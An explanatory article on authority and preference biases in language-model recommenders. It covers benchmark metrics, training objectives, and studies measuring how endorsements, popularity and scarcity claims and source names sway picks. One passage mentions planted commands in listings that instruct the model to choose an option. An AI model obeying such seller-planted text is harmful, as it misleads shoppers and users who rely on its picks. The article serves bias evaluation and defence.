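# Training language-model recommenders to resist preference and authority biases

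## How language models choose among options and how they are trained

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing and then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. These tasks include choosing a coat for a shopper, the most relevant papers for a scientist, or the strongest applicant for a recruiter. An *LLM recommender* is a language model that receives a request and a set of options, then picks from the options or ranks them.

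A language model choosing among options can go wrong in two related ways. *Authority bias* means choosing an option for prestige or an endorsement that has no bearing on how well it meets the request, such as picking a coat because a famous climber praised it. *Preference bias* means the model itself favours certain brands, sources or positions, regardless of what the user prefers. Researchers have tried to reduce both biases through further training, and how well that can work depends on how the model chooses and what the training rewards.

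People already spend money based on these picks. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that on Cyber Monday 2026, visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% from the year before and were 72% more likely than other visits to lead to a purchase. In a trade survey reported in Bennett's *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots* (2026), 49% of consumers planned to use AI for holiday purchases. Research assistants such as Google's and OpenAI's Deep Research make the same kind of selection among documents, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026).

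### From a request to a pick

For example, a user might ask for a winter coat that is fully waterproof, warm at −10 °C and priced at no more than 200 dollars. A shop's search returns three coats. Coat A is waterproof, is rated to −15 °C and costs 180 dollars. Coat B is rated to −12 °C and costs 190 dollars, but it is only water-resistant. Its description ends with "Recommended by a world-famous mountaineer". Coat C is waterproof and costs 120 dollars, but it is rated only to 0 °C. Coat A meets all three requirements, while B and C each miss one.

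The three coats form the *candidate pool*, the set of options the recommender chooses from. The mountaineer's praise is a *cue*, text or metadata attached to an option that may sway the choice. Metadata is the information around a description, such as the brand, star rating, or number sold. The *quality gap* is how much better the best option meets the stated criteria than its rivals do, here one requirement out of three.

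*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) breaks product recommendation into steps. The recommender extracts facts from the request and turns them into firm requirements and looser preferences. It then lists or receives candidates, drops those that violate a requirement, ranks the rest and recommends one. The paper's running example is a parent who needs a car with six seats for at most 20,000 dollars. A model that correctly notes the need for six seats but then filters for five has failed before comparing any cars, so better comparisons would not help. The paper lists 19 such failure modes. The steps describe the written answer, and the model's internal computation need not follow them.

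Software around the model combines the request and the three coat descriptions into one text, which the model continues. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation where the coat's name should come, and the choice is either the most probable name or a random draw weighted by those probabilities. Nothing in the text's format marks the temperature rating as a fact about the coat and the mountaineer's praise as incidental, so how much each affects the choice depends on what the model learned in training.

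A classical recommender instead learns from clicks, ratings and purchases, as Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues explain in *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026). It uses this past behaviour to rank options for the user to choose from. Coat B would rank high if people with similar histories had bought it. An endorsement can raise its rank by persuading people to buy it, but adding one sentence to a description usually has little effect until many people have reacted to it. With an LLM recommender, a sentence written by the seller can affect the recommendation on the very first request. Retailers already modify their websites to become more visible in AI recommendations, as Guo, Xu and Zhang note in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026).

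The same economists separate two modes of AI shopping. Under assistance, the AI draws up a shortlist and the consumer chooses, as with ChatGPT's shopping research. Under delegation, an agent selects one product and the consumer only approves the purchase, as Meta's Muse allows. If the recommender overrates coat B under assistance, coat A is still on the shortlist, and a shopper who cares about rain may notice the error. Under delegation, the shopper sees only B, probably with a plausible reason attached. Jarboe (2026), in *Shoppers Let AI Shop But Want The Final Say, Data Shows*, reported that most of the 1,000 holiday shoppers in a Samsung Ads survey wanted to review AI-assisted purchases, but a shopper who reviews only B will not learn from it that A was an option.

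Tang and colleagues study the case in which no person checks the choice. A research agent that picks a weak paper because of its authors' affiliation then bases its next step on that paper. Leaving the final choice to a person doesn't always prevent bad choices either. In the theoretical market that Guo and colleagues analyse, an assistant that ranks every product accurately makes some shoppers worse off, because the second product on the shortlist makes the price of the best one stand out and tempts them into a poorer purchase.

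### Measuring what a cue does

To measure how a cue affects a model's choice, an experimenter needs requests with a known best answer, and ordinary shopping requests rarely have one. When Hallak and colleagues checked 3,129 car recommendations against official records for just two attributes, drivetrain and transmission, they could settle only 390. Tang and colleagues therefore built their own pools of options for their benchmark, BiasRecBench. In the shopping part, the best product has every attribute in the query and each rival lacks exactly one. In the recruitment part, the best candidate satisfies three criteria and the others satisfy two. The model chooses from each pool twice, once without a cue and once with a cue attached to one of the worse options.

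Write $q_k$ for the $k$-th of $N$ requests, $O_k$ for its clean pool, $\tilde{O}_k$ for the pool with the cue, $o_k^*$ for the best option and $f$ for the recommender's pick. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f(q_k,O_k)=o_k^*\right]$$

$$\text{cued accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f(q_k,\tilde{O}_k)=o_k^*\right]$$

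$$\text{robustness rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f(q_k,\tilde{O}_k)=f(q_k,O_k)\right]$$

The two accuracies are the shares of correct picks without and with the cue. The *robustness rate* is the share of cases in which the pick stays the same after the cue is added. It does not depend on which option is best, so a recommender that makes the same wrong pick twice counts as robust. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the pick changes when only the cue changes. If the change is the addition of the cue, the flip rate is one minus the robustness rate. The flip rate also covers other changes, such as moving the praise from one coat to another or replacing the famous mountaineer with an unknown one.

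In each of these ten invented coat requests, coat A is the best option and the cue is praise for coat B.

| Request | Pick without the cue | Pick with the cue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | none |
| 2 | A | A | none |
| 3 | A | A | none |
| 4 | A | A | none |
| 5 | A | B | right to wrong |
| 6 | B | A | wrong to right |
| 7 | B | A | wrong to right |
| 8 | C | A | wrong to right |
| 9 | C | B | wrong to wrong |
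| 10 | B | B | none |

Without the cue, the recommender picks A on requests 1 to 5, a clean accuracy of 50%. With the cue, it picks A on requests 1 to 4 and 6 to 8, a cued accuracy of 70%. The pick stays the same on requests 1 to 4 and 10, so the robustness rate and the flip rate are both 50%. Praise for a worse coat has raised accuracy by 20 points and changed half of the picks. The change in accuracy is the three corrections minus the one loss, whereas the flip rate counts all four of these changes plus the switch from C to B. The recommender picks B on three requests both with and without the praise, so counting picks of B would not detect any of these changes.

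Suppose that before a round of training, this recommender picked A on requests 1 to 4 and B on the other six, with or without praise. Both of its accuracies were 40%, and its robustness rate was 100%. Training raised both accuracies and halved the robustness rate.

In recruitment tests by Tang and colleagues, the open model Qwen-14B chose the best candidate in 48.00% of clean cases. When a worse candidate carried a cue labelled FOMO ("fear of missing out", apparently a hint that other employers were competing for the person), the model chose the best candidate in 71.33% of cases. The robustness rate was 49.33%, so about half of the picks changed, and at most 13.67% of all cases can have gone from right to wrong. The cue may not have caused all of these changes, because the experimenters ran the models with some randomness in the answers. The same model's clean accuracy in recruitment also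 ranged from 48.00% to 81.25% across the tests of different cues, although a clean pool contains no cue.

After Tang and colleagues trained the same model on recruitment examples, its clean accuracy in the authority test rose from 71.33% to 78.00% and its cued accuracy rose from 68.00% to 76.00%, but its robustness rate fell from 74.67% to 70.67%. That fall amounts to about six picks across 150 test cases, too few to prove that training made the model less stable, but it does show that accuracy can rise while the robustness rate falls.

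A single flip rate also counts corrections and capitulations alike, a weakness that researchers have studied mostly outside shopping. Huang and Zhang (2026) point it out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, which tests how models respond when a user challenges their answer. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to give way to the user's stated view. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies AI agents that judge other systems' work. When given a stated verdict, the agents corrected 30% of the judgements they had got wrong. An instruction to guard against such verdicts cut harmful flips from 18% to 5%, but it also cut corrections from 30% to 12%. The instruction made the judges more stubborn, whereas *selectivity* means resisting misleading cues while still using informative ones.

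Whether a suggestion changes a model's answer also depends on how strongly the model preferred its original answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) treats an answer as flipping only if the push from the suggestion is at least as large as the lead the original answer had over the alternative. A model with a low flip rate may therefore have started with larger leads and be no more resistant to suggestion, so the study compares only items with similar leads. A large quality gap between options can similarly make a recommender look robust. When Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4o job candidates and an authority cue, its robustness rate was 86.5% if the best candidate led by one criterion and 99.5% if it led by two.

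Some picks change with the order of the options, even without a cue. Hallak and colleagues gave Llama-8B, a small model, pairs of cars in both orders, and in 94 of 367 trials it chose the first car listed both times. An experimenter who added praise and also happened to reorder the list would attribute those switches to the praise.

### What the training rewards

*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training in which the model imitates example answers. A developer writes, or has another model write, a good answer to the coat request, such as "Coat A, because it is the only one that is waterproof, warm enough and within budget." Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each successive word of this answer more probable, given the request and the words before it. The name of the right coat is only a small part of the text, so a model can match much of the example by copying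 the style of a careful comparison. In the basic form of the method, the model produces no answers of its own during training, so the examples correct its particular mistakes only if the developer has anticipated them.

*Preference optimisation* works with pairs of answers to the same request, and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In a common version, direct preference optimisation, training lowers the quantity

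$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the margin. What counts is the margin between the two answers, and anything that separates them can widen it. If the rejected answer always names the coat with the endorsement, the habit of avoiding endorsed coats widens the margin just as checking the waterproofing does.

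In *reinforcement learning* the model produces answers, a reward scores each one, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward for the coat request might be 1 for A and 0 for anything else. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The model produces a group of them, and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

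$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}$$

where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Suppose that six of eight answers name coat A and two name coat B. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes the six more likely and the two less so. If all eight name B, every reward is zero, there is no spread to divide by, and implementations set the advantages to zero. The model learns nothing from that prompt, even if the mountaineer's praise misled it eight times out of eight.

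Any of these methods can raise the share of correct picks, but a reward for correct picks does not by itself determine how the model should treat a cue. In GRPO, all eight answers respond to the same prompt, so the calculation never compares the pool with the praise to the same pool without it. A change of pick between the two is therefore penalized only if one of the picks is wrong.

Where the cues appear in the training data strongly affects what the model learns. If praise always goes to a worse coat, a model can earn full reward either by comparing all the coats or by ruling out the praised coat and comparing the rest. These strategies give different results only when someone praises the best coat, which the second strategy rules out. If praise mostly goes to the best coat, a model can earn most of the reward by picking the praised coat without comparing any. If the training data contain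 no praise, the reward doesn't directly shape how the model responds to it.

Ignoring every cue is also unsafe. Suppose a listing leaves out whether a coat is waterproof, but an independent laboratory reports that the coat passed a rain test. A recommender that discards the report because it comes from an authority loses its only evidence on one of the shopper's three requirements.

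## Authority bias: endorsements and prestige that change the choice

A laboratory's rain test and a mountaineer's praise both draw on the standing of their source, but only the rain test bears on a requirement in the shopper's request. Authority bias is the effect of standing by itself. Let $o^t$ be the option that carries an authority cue. With the request $q$, the clean pool $O$ and the cued pool $\tilde{O}$ as before, the recommender $f$ shows authority bias if

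$$\Pr[f(q,\tilde{O})=o^t]>\Pr[f(q,O)=o^t]$$

even though the cue does not change how well $o^t$ meets the request. The definition compares probabilities because a model that answers with some randomness may change its pick between two identical requests. It also requires the choice to move towards the option with the cue. If praise for coat B makes the recommender switch from coat A to coat C, the pick has changed, but not in the mountaineer's favour.

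An endorsement adds both a recommendation and the rank of the person making it. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) separates the effects of the two. Eleven models were given exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by a line stating which answer someone thinks is right, and the study varied that person's rank. On one set of medical questions, a small DeepSeek model got 54.3% right without the line. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. The line was otherwise the same, so the difference comes from rank. Other models showed less regular patterns, though higher rank generally reduced accuracy more.

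Other kinds of text can change the model's choice. A bandwagon cue presents an option as popular, such as "Over 100k+ Sold". A marketing cue offers a bargain or creates urgency, such as "Only 1 Left in Stock". A planted command directly instructs the model to pick the option.

### How much different cues are worth

Models respond very differently to these cues. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the difference in money. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. When GPT-4o chose headphones, "Recommended by audio experts" offset a price premium of 19.8%. A claim that the headphones were the best-selling ones, with over 100,000 customers, offset 21.4%, but "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" offset only 1.3%. "Only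 a few left in stock" offset 1.6%, slightly less than a neutral sentence did.

The expert's field also mattered. For GPT-4o, a recommendation of a coffee machine was worth 1.9% when it came from audio experts and 21.6% when it came from experts in the relevant field, so the model was responding to more than the word "experts". Expertise was worth less to Llama-3.3-70B (14.0%) and Claude Sonnet (1.6%). However, a model that reacts strongly to price will abandon the recommended product at a smaller price increase, so these percentages do not rank the models by their susceptibility to experts alone.

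Testing cues on identical options is risky because a weak cue can decide almost every choice when nothing else separates the products. In the same experiment, GPT-4o chose the headphones marked as scarce in 95% of trials when prices were equal, but a price difference of under 2% was enough to cancel that advantage.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found a similar order among cues for skincare products. They had three models choose between an unknown brand and a famous one with identical specifications, and added persuasive text to the unknown brand. The models chose the unknown brand 73.3% of the time with authority claims, 50.7% with popularity claims and 11.6% with scarcity claims, compared with about 4% without added text. The authority text included invented clinical trials, which would be real evidence about the product if they had taken place, so the 73.3% reflects both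 deference to science and a response to the claimed results. That rate also varied widely by model, from 55% for Claude Sonnet to 99% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The source of a label matters too. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned badges to products in a mock online shop. An "Overall Pick" badge made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to buy a product, and a "Sponsored" tag made them less likely to.

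### Authority cues on worse options

If two products are identical and cost the same, taking the one that an expert recommends does the shopper no harm. BiasRecBench attaches the cue to a worse option, so following it is a mistake. Tang and colleagues built 200 test items in each of three domains: scientific papers, shopping and recruitment. Each item has a pool of about five options. For a list of criteria $k_1,\dots,k_L$, the quality of an option is the number it meets,

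$$S(o\mid q)=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathbb{1}[o\text{ meets }k_j]$$

and every rival $o_i$ must satisfy

$$0<S(o^*\mid q)-S(o_i\mid q)\le\epsilon$$

where $o^*$ is the best option. The left side of the inequality guarantees that the best option really is better, and the right side keeps the rivals close. In shopping and recruitment, $\epsilon$ is 1. For papers, the measure is the score that reviewers gave: the best option is an accepted paper with a score above 7, and its rivals are borderline rejections with scores of 5 to 6. The right answer is less certain here, since another set of reviewers might have scored the papers differently.

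The authority cue takes a different form in each domain, so the three sets of authority results do not measure the same cue. For papers, it is a fixed sentence, for instance that the authors are senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, or that the paper is a finalist for a best paper award. In recruitment, another language model rewrites the candidate's profile to include a recommendation from someone such as a chief executive. In shopping, the model rewrites the product description to attribute an ordinary product to an invented "super brand", which is closer to brand prestige than to an endorsement. The badge "Amazon's Choice" counts as a bandwagon cue, although it is a retailer's endorsement.

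This table gives clean accuracy followed by cued accuracy, in per cent, for the four large models that Tang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Papers | Shopping | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 → 60.0 | 86.5 → 76.5 | 64.5 → 44.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 → 57.0 | 93.5 → 84.5 | 83.5 → 41.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 → 84.0 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 82.0 → 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0 → 68.0 | 89.5 → 84.0 | 80.0 → 74.5 |

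Accuracy fell in all twelve cases, by between 5.5 and 42 points. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest clean accuracy in every domain, yet it also had the largest drops on papers and in recruitment. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the sizes of these drops may not hold for current ones.

The accuracy drops on papers come almost entirely from right picks changing to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro's robustness rate on papers was 58%, which means 42% of its picks changed. Its accuracy fell by 38 points, so at most 2% of its picks can have gone from wrong to right.

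Randomness in the answers can explain only a little of this. Tang and colleagues also tested moving one of the rivals to the start or end of the list. This changed 2% of Gemini 3 Pro's picks on papers and 2.5% in recruitment, and any randomness between runs would have contributed to those changes. Authority cues changed 42% and 45%, respectively. The contrast is weaker for GPT-4o, where moving a rival changed 8% of picks on papers and authority cues changed 16%. The comparison is only approximate, because the clean pools or settings probably differed between tests, given that Gemini 3 Pro's clean accuracy in recruitment ranged from 56.5% to 91.0% across the tests of different cues.

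### Why a large lead hides the bias

In the recruitment test by Tang and colleagues, GPT-4o kept its picks more often under an authority cue when the best candidate led by two criteria than by one. The cue lowered its accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5% with the one-criterion lead, but did not lower it with the two-criterion lead (98.5% before, 99.0% after).

With the narrow lead, the endorsed candidate's share of picks rose from 13.0% to 26.5%. That 13.5-point gain equals the share of picks that changed, so every changed pick must have gone to the endorsed candidate. This is authority bias in the strict sense, since the choice moved only towards the endorsement.

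When the best candidate led by two criteria, the cue may have kept much of its influence but had almost no close decisions to change. With the narrower lead, the cue raised the odds of the cued candidate against the best one from 13:85 to 26.5:73.5, a factor of about 2.4. Without the cue, GPT-4o made an error in only 1.5% of the cases with the wider lead. Even if all of those errors favoured the candidate who later received the cue, multiplying the odds by the same factor would raise the error rate to only 3.5%. Accuracy would fall by two points, or four cases in 200.

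The narrow test may also be harder than its description suggests. Without the cue, GPT-4o picked a wrong candidate in 15% of cases, and in 13% it picked the one that would later receive the cue. Tang and colleagues write that they chose this candidate at random from the weaker ones. With about four weaker candidates in each pool, a random choice should have matched roughly a quarter of the errors. The cue probably went to the strongest rival, which would leave only two serious options in many of these pools. One of their shopping examples has only two, because the request is for a stainless steel frying pan and three of the five products are not stainless steel.

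Tang and colleagues found that authority cues also lowered the accuracy of a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, though by somewhat less. They compared Qwen-14B with DeepSeek-14B, a model of the same size trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. On papers, authority cues lowered Qwen's accuracy from 78% to 51% and DeepSeek's from 77% to 56%. In shopping, Qwen fell from 95% to 89.5% and DeepSeek from 95% to 90.5%.

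Reasoning improved the comparison of options somewhat but did not reliably protect against authority bias, most clearly in recruitment. Without the endorsement, DeepSeek, the reasoning model, scored 81.3% and the other model 71.3%. With it, they scored 68.7% and 68.0%, which removed nearly all of DeepSeek's lead. DeepSeek's robustness rate was also slightly lower in all three domains.

Mammen and colleagues also report that reasoning models remain susceptible, but their method does not really test this. They measured the probability each model gave to the answer letters instead of letting it write a response, so the reasoning models answered without reasoning first.

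### The same papers with different credentials

BiasRecBench adds a sentence of praise that would not normally appear in a paper's listing. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested the effect of credentials that listings already contain. They wrote 250 research questions across 25 topics in computer science and paired each question with ten real papers. Three came from the top prestige tier, three from the middle, two from the bottom and two from recent work. Eight models each recommended one paper per question.

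Every paper kept its title and abstract, and only the metadata changed. In the swapped condition, high-prestige and low-prestige papers exchanged venues, citation counts and authors' h-indices. An author's h-index is the largest number $h$ such that $h$ of the author's papers have at least $h$ citations each. In one example, a leading-conference paper with 767 citations swapped credentials with a minor-journal paper with 60. In the boosted condition, middle-tier papers received inflated credentials. For one paper, the citation count rose from 22 to 110 and an author's h-index rose from 4 to 77.

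Swapping changed 39.2% of recommendations, and boosting changed 21.7%. These figures include runs with prompts to ignore prestige. With a neutral prompt, swapping changed 44.2%. The final column below compares how often each model picked a boosted paper with the rate expected from random choice.

| Model | Changed after swapping | Changed after boosting | Boosted papers picked, relative to chance |
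|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 1.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 1.10 |

Jinadu and colleagues treat a recommendation that changes when only the metadata changes as "by construction, evidence of bias". That would be true of a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. But they ran each combination of model, prompt, condition and question only once, at default settings that leave some randomness in the answers, and did not measure how often rerunning an identical prompt changes the recommendation.

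### Separating prestige from randomness

Repeating an identical request can change many of a model's answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models as judges of other systems' answers and found that repetition changed 13.3% and 13.9% of their verdicts. With the randomness setting at zero, the rates were still 2.8% and 7.9%. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured rates from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models making clinical decisions. Neither study involved recommending papers, so it would be wrong to subtract these rates from 39.2%, but they are too large to ignore.

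Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how randomness enters a flip rate when there are two possible decisions, and the same algebra covers any number of options. Let $p_i$ be the probability of picking paper $i$ with its original metadata and $p'_i$ the probability after the change. If the model answers once under each condition, the chance that the two picks differ is

$$1-\sum_i p_i p'_i=\frac{1}{2}\Big(1-\sum_i p_i^2\Big)+\frac{1}{2}\Big(1-\sum_i p_i'^2\Big)+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i(p_i-p'_i)^2$$

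The first two terms on the right are the average rate at which picks change on a plain rerun. Only the last term comes from the metadata, and because it is a square, it stays small even when the effect is substantial.

Suppose a recommender choosing between coats A and B picks A 80% of the time when the request doesn't praise B and 60% of the time when it does. Rerunning the same request changes the pick in 32% of cases without the praise and 48% with it, an average of 40%. Comparing one run without the praise to one run with it gives different picks 44% of the time, which is the flip rate. The praise lowered A's share of picks by 20 percentage points, but the flip rate is only four points above the average rerun rate. A high flip rate can therefore be mostly due to randomness, even though a real bias can be present when it is close to the rerun rate.

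Llama 3.1 changed its recommendation almost three times as often as GPT-5.4 after swapping, but some of that gap may come from greater randomness in Llama's answers. An audit can account for this by also reporting how often a model's recommendation changes when the same prompt is rerun, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) does.

Jinadu and colleagues' data nevertheless show that a good part of the swapping effect is real. Top-tier papers received 52.1% of recommendations with authentic metadata, and the same papers received 32.5% after swapping. Randomness alone would have left this share roughly unchanged, because it moves individual picks in both directions. The new metadata must therefore have shifted at least 19.6% of recommendations, which is half of the 39.2% that changed. The other half could be due to either credentials or randomness.

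The same calculation gives a much lower minimum for boosting. The shares of the four tiers shifted by only three points in total, while the change rate was 21.7%. Boosting may have moved picks between papers in the same tier, which this calculation would miss, but randomness could also explain most of the 21.7%.

### Did the recommendations follow prestige?

A change in response to metadata is authority bias only if it favours the more prestigious option. After the metadata swap, only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to a paper with a higher authority score. This low share may result from how Jinadu and colleagues scored the changes, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the audit's conclusion that models follow prestige. In their example, the swap gave the conference paper's score of 0.912 to the minor journal paper and the journal paper's 0.157 to the conference paper. A model that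 follows credentials would then switch from the conference paper to the journal paper. If the scoring still uses the conference paper's old score, that switch counts as a tie at 0.912, and most other switches away from the conference paper count as a fall.

Jinadu and colleagues do not state whether they scored the abandoned paper before or after the swap. The results fit a score from before the swap, because about 4% of the changes under swapping were ties and almost none were under boosting. More than half of the original picks were already in the top tier, so they had little room to move up. The 40.9% is therefore weak evidence either way. The fall in the top tier's share is more informative, though it shows only that the original favourites were picked less often, not exactly which credentials led to the new picks.

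Boosting should give a cleaner test because it only adds prestige. Here 68.2% of the changed recommendations went to a paper with a higher score. But if the abandoned paper again keeps its original score, some of that tilt is automatic, because even a random move to a boosted paper counts as a rise. The rate at which models picked boosted papers is a more direct measure. Jinadu and colleagues report a rate of 27.1%, compared with 25.6% by chance, or 1.06 times as often. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 2 picked boosted papers slightly less often than chance.

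Chance is a poor benchmark, though, because middle-tier papers started below it. With authentic metadata, they made up 30% of each pool but received only 20.8% of recommendations, so a paper could gain substantially from its new credentials and still be picked at close to the chance rate. It would be better to compare the boosted papers with the same papers before the boost. The nearest available figure is the whole middle tier's share of recommendations, which rose from 20.8% to 22.8%. This suggests that inflated credentials had a weak effect on average, though Qwen 2.5 picked boosted papers 1.43 times as often as chance and may well be an exception.

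Even these figures are inconsistent. The audit describes one boosted paper in each pool of ten, which would make the chance rate 10%, but a chance rate of 25.6% implies two or three. If all the boosted papers came from the middle tier, they also cannot have received 27.1% of recommendations, because that whole tier received 22.8%. At least one of these numbers must come from a different count, and the evidence from boosting is hard to rely on until the discrepancy is explained.

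### Which credentials matter most

Jinadu and colleagues ran a separate pilot to find out which credentials have the most influence. They showed a model ten copies of the same title and abstract that differed only in their metadata. After 15,000 runs on three small models, they estimated how strongly each credential predicted the choice and scaled the weights to add up to 1. Publication venue had the largest weight (0.35), followed by the median h-index of a paper's authors (0.29), the highest h-index among them (0.19) and the citation count (0.14). Institutional affiliation had almost no influence (0.03).

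Venue is the strongest single signal, but the two h-index measures together outweigh it, so the authors' standing matters at least as much as where they published. These weights are relative, and the total effect is small. Adding all five credentials improved the statistical model's fit by only about 3%, and the pilot included none of the large commercial models.

The near-zero weight for affiliation seems to conflict with BiasRecBench, where cues naming MIT, Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped to cut accuracy on papers by up to 38 points. The two experiments used different models and presented affiliation differently. The audit lists it as one field among several, while BiasRecBench often puts it in a sentence that also praises the work, including one with the claim that three senior area chairs recommended the paper as a "Must-Accept". Such a claim reports an expert judgement of the paper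 itself, so the large drops don't isolate the effect of an institution's name.

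## Preference bias: brands, sources and positions the model favours

The name of an institution or brand can sway a recommender even without added praise, because the model learned about many names in training. This is a preference bias, and models have similar biases towards certain positions in a list. An experimenter can add the mountaineer's sentence to the description of coat B and delete it again, but the maker's name is part of the listing, and whatever the model associates with that maker affects every request in which the name appears. The invented "super brand" in BiasRecBench is an authority cue, since a model cannot have learned to favour a brand that does not exist.

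A recommender should serve the user's preferences, so if a shopper asks for a particular brand, it is correct to pick that brand. Preference bias appears when the shopper has not mentioned brands and the model keeps picking the same one anyway. Researchers use "preference" for both what the shopper wants and the model's bias. They also use it for any regularity in a model's choices, including a tendency to choose cheaper products, which most shoppers would welcome.

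### The same article under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, most of them small, for preferences among news outlets, research venues and online shops. In the direct tests, a model ranked two names, for example by journalistic standards. In the indirect tests, it chose which of two news articles to publish, where the articles had the same meaning but carried different outlets' names. The research version used two paraphrases of the same abstract with different venues attached, and the shopping version used two shops' listings with the same product, price and description.

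If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times a model chose source $i$ over source $j$, the preference percentage of source $i$ is

$$P(s_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}}{\sum_{j\neq i}(w_{ij}+w_{ji})}$$

A model that ignored names would choose each source about 50% of the time. If a model had a complete and consistent ranking, the sources' rates would be spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. For five of the models, the table gives the standard deviation in the direct test and then in the indirect test.

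| Model | News outlets | Research venues | Shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.0 → 18.1 | 29.5 → 13.7 | 27.9 → 18.3 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 → 19.6 | 29.3 → 14.7 | 28.1 → 20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 → 19.0 | 23.1 → 6.9 | 16.6 → 1.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.5 → 16.9 | 23.5 → 6.4 | 28.8 → 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 21.3 → 4.1 | 8.4 → 10.8 | 16.6 → 0.0 |

Asking a model which sources it prefers is a poor way to predict what it will choose. Ministral-8B gave an almost complete ranking of the shops when asked, but the shop's name hardly affected which products it chose. However, a near-zero spread between shops does not prove that a model is impartial. Khan and colleagues balanced the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first one would also choose each shop 50% of the time.

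The leanings depend on context. *The New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. The leanings also depend on which identifier is used. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name, but 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Rankings by name and by web address correlate highly, which suggests that models usually connect the two. An impostor with a similar-looking address might benefit from the same association.

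Khan and colleagues also replaced the names with credentials, such as a venue's h5-index, which is the h-index of its papers from the last five complete years. All the models favoured venues with a higher h5-index, but they responded inconsistently to news outlets' credentials. GPT-4.1-Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but outlets with more followers when choosing articles. Models also treated an outlet's age differently from its founding year, although the two give the same information. A preference for a famous outlet is therefore unlikely to be simply a preference for older outlets or those with more followers.

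Khan and colleagues tested whether these leanings matter for real news, using 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. The models chose one of three articles about each event, with the outlets' names shown, hidden or swapped. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, as their rankings in the controlled tests predicted. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Hiding the names removed only part of the skew against right-leaning articles, because the text alone also produced some of it.

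Telling a model not to be swayed by preconceptions about news sources had little effect, and sometimes it increased the share of left-leaning and centrist picks. Prompts had more effect when they told the model what to look for. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to choose by price. However, few of these sellers are well known, so the model probably had no strong preference to overcome.

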